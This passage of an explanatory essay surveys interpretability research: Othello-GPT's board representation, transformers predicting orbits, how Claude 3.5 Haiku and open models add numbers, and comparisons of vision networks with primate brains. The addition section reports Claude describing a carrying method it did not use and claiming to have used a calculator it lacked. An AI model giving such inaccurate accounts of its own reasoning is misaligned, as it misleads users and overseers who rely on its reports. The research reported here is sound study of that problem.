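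The report's best guess is that the network uses a collection of independent rules, though it does not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. It points out that the network occasionally makes illegal moves that a simple Othello program would never make, which fits a collection of imperfect rules.

A reader replied in the comments that any algorithm run in parallel might look like this. In a circuit that adds all the columns of a sum at once, each component does only a simple true-or-false operation, and no single part looks like addition. On this view, researchers should check whether a short procedure generates the whole list of rules. If the rule for A4, B4 and C4 has a counterpart in every row, the network has learned one principle, though it may store a separate copy for each row, which Kumar and colleagues would call fracture. If the rules differ from place to place for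 no reason, there may be no compact algorithm to find.

### Testing a world model by what the network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for a world model by giving a trained network a small amount of new data and observing how it generalised, without looking at its activations. Many rules fit a small dataset, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of them over others. A network that has learned the Othello board should tend towards rules about the board.

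Their inductive bias probe has five steps. (It is a test of learning, unlike the probes described so far.)

1. The researchers choose a hypothesis about the states behind the data. In Othello, the state is the board, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board.
2. They make many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state. For Othello they made 100 datasets of 100 examples, giving each board a random 0 or 1 in each dataset.
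3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new labels.
4. Every copy predicts labels for the same new inputs.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label from nearly every copy, and two that lead to different boards should agree only by chance.

Because the labels are random, an unfamiliar board has no correct answer, so the test measures only whether predictions agree where they should. One score covers pairs with the same board and another covers pairs with different boards. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state.

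Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer made a legal top choice 99.9 percent of the time. But it scored only 0.70 on pairs with the same board, about the same as an untrained network's 0.71. On pairs with different boards it scored 0.62, worse than the untrained network's 0.84. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same moves, scoring 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on boards that allow different moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board, the result was often wrong in some squares but still implied the right legal moves. The original training rewarded only legal moves, so board details that do not affect them may have had little influence.

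These scores are compatible with the successful probes, even though they come from a larger transformer than Othello-GPT. Activations that represent the board may also represent the last move or the order of play, and a network that learns from 100 arbitrary labels may rely on that information instead of the board. The transformer did better on ordinary questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. Training on Othello moves raised its accuracy on that question from 75.4 to 95.6 percent. It had evidently learned something useful about the board, though not in a form that made it treat each board as a single state.

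### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

The orbit experiment used the same idea. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position, even for solar systems outside its training data.

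For the inductive bias probe, the researchers defined the state as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned copies of the transformer on labels that were simple functions of this state, then compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

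They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, using the true force at 1 percent of the points. The predictions were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes the force the same at any distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from an oracle given the true state, symbolic regression found Newton's formula in all five samples.

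The strange formulas describe the network's predictions and were not found stored inside it. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and the search returns a formula even if no short one fits well. Disagreement between samples is therefore good evidence that the predictions do not follow one simple law, but the cosines mean little. The oracle also had an advantage, because the transformer had to infer masses and velocities from positions. The transformer may have failed because it never represented them, or because fine-tuning did not use them.

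Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor too. These models train on large amounts of text about physics, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that Newton's law applied as well as use it.

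### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued that features of the original design had made Newton's law hard to learn. One was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each position coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. In the published network, the best linear direction for a coordinate explained 86 percent of its variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which a network cannot compute well from such imprecise positions.

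Liu and colleagues therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated as the networks continued an orbit, sometimes sending the planet into the sun. To make the networks tolerate imperfect inputs, the researchers added random noise to the positions during training. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than ones that used tokens.

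The networks still did not learn Newton's law precisely unless their context was very short. Liu and colleagues varied the context length, the number of past positions available for each prediction, and used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. With a context of 100 positions, the probes explained about 99.8 percent of the variation in the ellipse and about 90 percent in the force. With a context of two, they explained about 90 percent for the ellipse and about 99.9 percent for the force. The balance shifted gradually between these two lengths. The team concludes that the long-context network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, whereas the short-context network calculates the force.

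Two positions are enough because Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, which is the change in its velocity. To predict the future, one needs the current position and velocity, and two positions a known time apart provide both, at least approximately. If Δt is the time between positions, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms repeat the planet's last step in a straight line, which is how it would move without gravity, and the last term adds the effect of gravity. For example, suppose the orbit is a circle of radius 1, in units where G times the mass of the sun is 1, and Δt = 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0), its previous position was (0.9801, −0.1987), and its acceleration towards the sun is (−1, 0). The formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as the next position, and the true one is (0.9801, 0.1987). Without the gravity term,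 the formula would give (1.0199, 0.1987), which is outside the orbit.

In principle, the same two positions also determine the whole ellipse, but the network does not need the ellipse to predict the next position. When 100 positions are available, fitting an ellipse averages out noise. The networks with longer contexts did predict orbits more accurately, so the most Newtonian network was not the best predictor.

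The context length is part of the architecture, and Liu and colleagues' choice of it influenced which organisation the network learned, although they did not write a force or an ellipse into the network. Zhong and colleagues had done something similar in clock arithmetic, where changing the strength of attention switched networks between the clock and pizza methods.

The reply only partly repairs the original experiment. Its simplified dataset gives the sun the same mass in every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. Two positions give the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so they cannot reveal an unknown mass. The network would need at least three positions to measure how far the path bends. With a fixed mass, the force depends only on the current position, so an untrained network would be a useful control. The long-context network already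 provides a partial one, since it receives the same position but represents the force less exactly.

### Decodable, used and general

The Othello board can be decoded from Othello-GPT's activations, and edits to those activations show that the model uses the board to choose moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether a structure also governs what a network learns next, and it found that the board only partly governs Othello-GPT's later learning.

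For orbits, researchers have tested these properties in different networks. Vafa and colleagues' network failed to generalise according to Newton's law, possibly in part because its map of space was poor. Liu and colleagues' short-context network encodes the force in a form that can be decoded, but they did not edit the encoded force to see whether the prediction changed, so we can only infer that the network uses it. They speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations far outside its training.

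Doubling the force in the circular orbit should move the next position from 0.980 to 0.940 along the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. If the network adds a force term, an edit along the direction found by the probe should produce the same shift. To test generalisation, researchers could fine-tune the network on a few orbits around a heavier star and check whether its predictions for other orbits change by the right amount.

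The orbit networks trained from scratch could not have copied Kepler or Newton, because their data contained only positions. The main Othello network was trained only on random games, so in both cases any match with human theories arose by convergence. But the researchers chose which human concepts to look for, and that choice can mislead. For example, probes explained about 90 percent of the variation in force even in the long-context network. If the researchers had not also looked for ellipses, they might have taken this as evidence that the network had discovered Newton's law.

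## How a language model adds two numbers and how it says it did

Children learn at school to work out 36 + 59 in columns. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which makes 95. They have to add the units first because the tens total depends on the carry. A language model that answers immediately has nowhere to write down the carried 1 and must get from the prompt to "95" in a single pass through its layers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, does this.

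### Two pathways that meet at 95

The researchers first trained a second network, called a transcoder, to replace the model's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active for an average token. Because the features add their outputs to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate how strongly each one raised or lowered the activation of later features. They drew the main connections as an attribution graph, a map of how the model reached one answer. To see what each feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

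In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits, combining 6 and 9 to reach a feature for sums ending in 5. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out, each pathway supplies only a constraint, and the two constraints together give the right answer. The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. Any estimate within four of the true sum would give the same answer.

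The feature for "6 + 9" works like an entry in an addition table. The model needs an intermediate step of this kind because a single step cannot detect a total of exactly 95. In an ordinary layer, a feature's input is a weighted sum, so here it is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. Suppose a feature had a positive input for both 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, which each make 95. The inputs for 36 + 58 and 37 + 59 contain the same four amounts, so they add up to the same positive total. At least one of them must therefore be positive, and the feature would also respond to 94 or 96.

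To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the features for the approximate size of the numbers weakened the estimate without affecting the last digit. This is good evidence that the pathways are largely separate. The particular wrong answers are harder to explain. The answer 98 ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, but suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

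These results don't quite rule out that the model carries. By the school method, 39 + 59 is also 98, so a model that carries would make the same mistake if its 6 were changed to a 9. A swap that removes the carry would be a clearer test. If researchers replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with one for "2 + 1", a model that carries would get 3 in the units column, have nothing to carry, and answer 83. If the model estimates the size of the sum separately, it should answer 93.

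The "6 + 9" feature is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps the model predict the final 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model has evidently learned something more general than the answers to written sums.

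The graph is only an approximation. The transcoder's reconstruction error for Haiku was about 22 percent, and the researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand. The graph also does not show how the attention heads selected the information they brought in.

### The explanation Claude gives

The researchers also asked Claude to give 36 + 59 in one word and then to explain briefly how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Claude was right to mention 6 + 9, because the model does use a memorised fact about those digits, but the researchers found no step that corresponds to carrying a 1 into the tens column.

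The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many descriptions of the school method, and a model that predicts such text well will reproduce them, whatever it does internally. Training on bare sums rewards any mechanism that gives the right number. So the model's explanation imitates the descriptions in its training text and does not match the computation behind its answer.

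Some of the model's written reasoning does match its computation. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude got its answer from the square root of 64, as it said. But in another that required the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. Steps written before an answer differ from an explanation given afterwards, because each step becomes input for the next. If Claude first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", the later steps can use that 1, and it may then follow the school method.

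### A helix, a bag of heuristics and a shared adder

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, whose weights anyone can examine. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the 10,000 sums right. Each model receives 36 as a single token, so nothing in the input shows that it ends in 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models nevertheless represent numbers on a generalised helix. The helix combines a line, along which the numbers increase steadily, with four circles, which they go around once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively. On each circle, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles, as in the clock method.

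| Steps per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The line can rule out 195. Using several circles, as in clock arithmetic, helps rule out near misses. For example, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100 but opposite each other on the circle of two.

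To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activations for that number with the values the helix formula gives for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so the formula does not fit just any data.

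Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum itself at the equals sign. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers there, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then form the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They consider this compelling evidence for the clock method. But the pizza method also arrives at the angle of the sum, so a helix for the sum does not show how the model computed it.

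In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. Using interchange interventions, they found a circuit that accounts for 96 percent of the performance of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for any one operation. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range.

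Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a heuristic, and they think the model adds with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour sums in the nineties and another odd sums, and the model would answer 95 because that sum gets the most support overall. They matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if it overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60 percent, and the team defined the patterns after looking at the neurons. The 91 percent would therefore be more convincing if unimportant neurons rarely passed the same test.

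In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model works out 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, much as a person might. It does this even though language models represent the months on a circle of twelve, which would have let it move six places round the circle instead. When the researchers moved the relevant activations from month questions into unrelated sums, the model gave the predicted total in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. It never answered with a month. Moving activations from 6 + 8 into a different month question made it answer "February".

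Much of this adding depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there. Silencing them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while silencing all the others in that layer only cut it to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group produces the angle of the sum on its own circle. One pair distinguishes odd sums from even ones. When the team silenced this pair on the month questions, the model gave more probability to answers next to the correct one.

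Neurons in Llama can also multiply two readings, which neurons in an ordinary layer cannot do. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from each number. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine the two numbers. They studied only one model and did not find out how it turns 14 into February.

### Where the accounts conflict

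These accounts partly describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 is a heuristic when viewed alone and part of a circle when viewed with the other neurons that share its period. In Claude, the last-digit pathway does roughly the job of the circle of ten, and the estimate could come from a circle with a longer period or from the line. The neuron counts also differ, partly because Nikankin and colleagues counted every neuron that matters from the middle of the model to its output, while Feucht and colleagues looked for the ones that form the sum in a single layer.

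The disagreement is over whether one principle generates all the heuristics, as in the debate about Othello-GPT. If the neurons implement a clock, silencing one period should disturb sums across the whole range. If they implement separate rules, silencing a neuron should mainly affect the sums that meet its condition, and the model may fail where it lacks a rule. The evidence on the 28 neurons favours the clock in Llama 3.1 8B, at least for small numbers.

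Circles probably do not explain everything, though. The helix did worse than a purely statistical summary of the same size when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation. Claude also has features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and these are hard to describe with circles. Claude and Llama may also use different mechanisms, since circuits can differ a lot even between similar models. None of the four accounts includes a carry from the units to the tens.

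The circles with periods of two, five and ten have a human origin, since they suit the decimal system in which people write numbers. A model trained on text in another base might well develop different circles. But the decimal system is a feature of the training text, and people can use it without representing numbers on circles.

### Coalitions of mechanisms

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann argue from cases like 36 + 59 that a language model's outputs come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which may complement, duplicate or drown out one another. They call this polyphony. They compare it to a jury whose members are replaced every day and work from the notes of earlier members, so that the jury returns a single verdict without any juror having grasped the whole case.

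A person who can explain how to carry can probably do it, and the explanation probably describes how they add. Queloz and Beckmann think these inferences are unsafe for a language model, because separate mechanisms may support explaining and adding. In an even clearer example they give, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then tried to complete a poem by rhyming "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

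A wrong answer can also mislead us about what a model computed. Llama 3.1 8B gets some month questions wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues moved the activations from such questions into an addition problem, the model gave the correct total (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month. Similarly, a transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan sometimes made impossible turns. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague recovered an accurate street map from its activations and traced the errors to the step that locates the taxi on the map.

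Success is no more reliable as evidence. One GPT-2 model classified film reviews reliably, but it did so partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. But Queloz and Beckmann warn against dismissing a competent performance because it involves a rough heuristic. An estimate of 92 for 36 + 59 is wrong on its own, but it is accurate enough to be part of a method that gives 95.

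The argument is convincing as a warning, but it could make claims of competence hard to refute, because a model's defender can always suggest that a sound mechanism was present and that others overrode it. To support such a claim, researchers should find the mechanism and show that strengthening it restores the right answers. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of bracket balancing in which amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

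Their contrast with people also needs support. They concede that the human brain does many things at once, but argue that a person's abilities occur together reliably enough for the usual inferences to work. This empirical claim is plausible for many skills, but it may not hold for people's accounts of their own thinking.

### How people add 36 and 59

Claude doesn't add by the school method, but people may not either, so this doesn't show that Claude adds differently from people. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head might add 60 to 36 and take away 1. People also seem to judge the size of a sum separately from calculating it. When checking a proposed answer, they usually reject a wildly wrong one faster than a near miss, so 135 should be easier to reject than 96.

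People also misreport how they reach their conclusions. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about what usually causes it, instead of observing their own thinking. Claude does something close to this when it describes carrying. However, a person who consciously carries a 1 may be able to report it accurately, so the experiment does not show how reliable people's reports about sums are.

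To compare Claude's addition with people's, researchers would need data on quick mental answers, especially wrong ones. Someone who answers 85 to 36 + 59 may have forgotten the carry, or may have got the last digit right but underestimated the size of the sum. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with 42 + 53, which also equals 95 but has no carry, so only the poor estimate could produce 85. A poor estimate could also be too high and give 105. Researchers could compare how often people answer 85 or 105 with the probabilities a model assigns to those answers.

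Response times would also help test whether people add in columns, because sums with a carry should then take longer than matched sums without one. Researchers could also interrupt people at set times and ask them to choose between 95 and 96 or between 95 and 135. If an estimate runs alongside the exact calculation, people should be able to reject 135 while they are still guessing between 95 and 96. Testing for circles would require recordings of brain activity from before people say or see the answer. If people use circles, activity for the answers 85 and 95 should be more alike than activity for 86 and 95, even though 86 is closer to 95.

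To check people's reports, researchers could ask them how they solved each sum and compare the answers with how long they took and what errors they made. People who report carrying should be slower when there is a carry, while people who report rounding 59 up to 60 should find numbers ending in 9 easy. Researchers could also ask other volunteers, who see only the sums, to guess how someone would solve them. If these guesses fit the data as well as the solvers' reports do, the reports probably come from common knowledge about arithmetic. The same control would work for Claude, with another model guessing how Claude got 95. If people's reports fit the data better than the guesses do, and Claude's do not, that would be evidence of a real difference between people and Claude.

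## Image-recognition networks compared with human vision

Vision allows a more direct comparison with people than addition does. Neuroscientists have recorded single neurons in monkeys looking at thousands of images, and psychologists have collected people's answers and mistakes on similar images. Researchers have used both to test whether networks recognise objects the way primates do.

### Scoring a network against a brain

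Most neural scores concern the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, a region late in the primate visual system that helps to recognise objects. Researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network. For each neuron, they train a linear probe on some of the images to predict the neuron's firing rate from the activations in one layer, then test it on the rest. They repeat this for every layer and score the network by how much of the variation in firing the best layer predicts. The public leaderboard Brain-Score ranks networks this way. As with any probe, a good prediction does not show that the network and the brain compute the information in the same way.

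In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how much a network's activations differ for every pair of images, do the same for neurons in the brain, and correlate the two lists of differences. The score is high if, for example, a cat and a dog produce similar activity in both systems and a car produces very different activity in both.

Researchers can also compare mistakes, but they have to correct for chance. Two observers who each get 90 percent of images right will agree on 82 percent even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

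κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 91 percent, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a 2020 test of this kind, people and a range of networks agreed little more than chance would predict. Later networks trained on far more images did better, but a substantial gap remained.

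### Better accuracy, worse match

In 2013 and 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex do. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. More accurate networks also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The classifiers had not been trained on brain data, so they seemed to have converged with the brain independently. This raised the hope that better engineering would automatically produce better models of the brain.

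Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the relationship between networks' accuracy and their match to the brain has since reversed. They first used Brain-Score's recordings from two macaques that had viewed objects on unrelated backgrounds. Networks' scores for predicting the neurons' responses rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, until accuracy reached about 70 percent. At that level, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the responses. Above it, scores fell as accuracy rose.

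In the second dataset, monkeys had looked at different points in natural images, which produced a map of neural activity across each image. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks from a public library and measured their accuracy on a version of ImageNet that five people had also completed. About 30 percent (111) matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. Yet EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than the people, matched the neural activity no better than a network from 2019.

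The third dataset came from ClickMe, an online game in which people teach a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the important parts of an image. For each network, the team calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect its decision, then correlated the resulting map with the one made from people's highlights. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in people's maps. It had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The match dropped sharply among more accurate networks because they relied more on features such as background textures and written labels.

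This last comparison is the most informative because it shows what the networks do differently. But people's maps record what they think is important, while a network's map shows only how sensitive it is to small changes. The cause of the decline is also unclear. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, training data nor architecture explained which ones matched primates better.

Harmonization can bring networks closer to people again by training them to classify images while keeping their pixel maps close to people's ClickMe maps. Harmonized networks relied less on backgrounds and watermarks, and their sensitivity to adversarial attacks became more human-like. They also predicted the activity of IT neurons better, which is the strongest result because training used no neural recordings. Because the likeness came from human data, it is not evidence of convergence.

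### Metamers

A network can give the right answer for every natural image and still discard information that people use. Suppose a program identifies words by their letters and ignores their order. It could score perfectly on a vocabulary without anagrams, but it would respond to "tpnhleae" exactly as it does to "elephant". Two stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in a system are called metamers for that system.

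In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

1. They chose a stage of the network, meaning one of its layers or blocks of layers, and recorded its activations for a natural image.
2. They ran the network on random noise and measured how far its activations at that stage were from the recorded ones.
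3. They changed every pixel slightly in the direction that reduced the distance, and repeated this until the activations nearly matched. The network's weights stayed fixed.
4. They asked people to assign the finished image to one of 16 categories.

Later stages depend only on the matched one, so their activations match too, and the network classifies the metamer the same way as the natural image. The team accepted a metamer only if its activations matched those of the original far more closely than the activations of random pairs of natural stimuli matched each other, and if the network classified it the same way as the original.

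The first tests used five standard vision networks, which ranked between 1st and 59th on Brain-Score at the time. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original images, and people recognised them. Recognition fell for later stages, and at the last stages it was close to the chance level of one in 16. Many of these images looked like noise, though the networks still classified them as reliably as the originals. Five networks trained on larger datasets gave similar results. So did two speech networks, in tests where listeners had to identify the middle word of a two-second clip from a list of 793 words.

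Recognition requires discarding some information, such as the angle of the light, and later stages cannot recover what earlier stages discard. Metamers show whether a network discards the same information as people do, and at which stage the two diverge. Accuracy scores cannot show this because they measure only the final answer, usually on natural images, in which the features people use and those a network uses tend to occur together.

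Training networks on adversarial examples made their metamers more recognisable, while adding random changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images in every network tested, including those trained without category labels and those whose training made them rely less on texture. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between Brain-Score results and how well people recognised the metamers, after correcting for testing several brain areas.

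Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers made from the late stages of a standard network. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people tended to recognise the same sets of metamers that other networks did. If all the networks had shared one non-human strategy, they should have recognised one another's metamers, so much of the difference from people seems to be specific to each network.

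Passing the test would prove little, since a system that copied its input unchanged would pass. Individual people might also have peculiarities of this kind, but nobody can compute metamers for a brain as they can for a network. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them. That is true, but people might still have them. *MAME*, a newer method, uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers, which may help to show whether they do.

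### What prediction scores leave untested

Bowers and colleagues object that a prediction score does not test any hypothesis about how vision works. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although their mechanisms have nothing in common. To find out whether two systems share a mechanism, researchers should change one thing at a time, for example by giving a picture of a cat the texture of an elephant's skin. People usually answer "cat", while networks often classify the picture by its texture. Brain-Score includes data from experiments that varied images in this way, but it averages over the conditions, which hides the effect of each change.

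Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to images so that each patch's position gave away the image's category, and a network learned to classify the images by the patches. When they placed patches close together for categories that produced similar activity in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the distances between the network's activations resembled those between the monkeys' neural responses. This network then scored about as well on representational similarity as networks trained on natural images, even though it largely ignored the objects.

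The experiment shows that a network can score highly using an entirely different strategy, but not that ordinary networks do so, because the researchers arranged the patches to produce this match. Bowers and colleagues suspect that texture plays a similar role in natural images, because objects of the same shape often share a texture. They also point out that the scores rest on little data, with Brain-Score's IT results coming from five studies with three monkeys in total. One network ranked in the top ten on one dataset for the primary visual cortex, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245.

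The journal published many replies. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative models and favour handling each phenomenon separately. They defend shared public benchmarks and plan to add new comparisons with people. Bowers and colleagues did discuss older psychological models that identify objects from their parts, but these cannot take photographs as input. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that networks can express many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks does not refute the approach. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly see networks as a general modelling framework for psychology.

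Others accept much of the criticism but propose different remedies. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, recommend tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, say that the mismatch is getting worse as networks grow and call for better data and learning algorithms. Bowers and colleagues reply that they do not want to abandon networks, but insist that models should explain vision, not merely predict data.

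The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a public benchmark could report the result of each controlled experiment separately. The objection also applies outside vision, for example to Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices.

### Do capable networks represent the world alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

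One test compared a vision network with a language model using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The vision network processed the images, and the language model processed the captions. Each item's neighbours in a model were the ten other items with the most similar activations, and its score was the fraction of neighbours that the two models shared. For example, a picture of a bridge scored 0.3 if three of its ten neighbours were the same in both models. The average score was higher for more capable language models.

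Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections of items. For one pair of networks, the overlap between their neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both networks may be the only other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car in the language model. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but not fine detail. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew.

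Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned the similarity scores themselves. Some scores rise when networks have wider layers, even if their activations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs and so more chances of a lucky match. The team therefore shuffled the captions many times, found a threshold τ that shuffled scores rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

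calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. The team applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Brbić describes the MIT researchers' response as very constructive.

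In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) say the calibration may have removed too much. In one family of language models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA into a falling one, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They consider agreement on overall structure an open question. They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the choice of scale, since the ten nearest items in a huge collection are much closer than the ten nearest in a small one.

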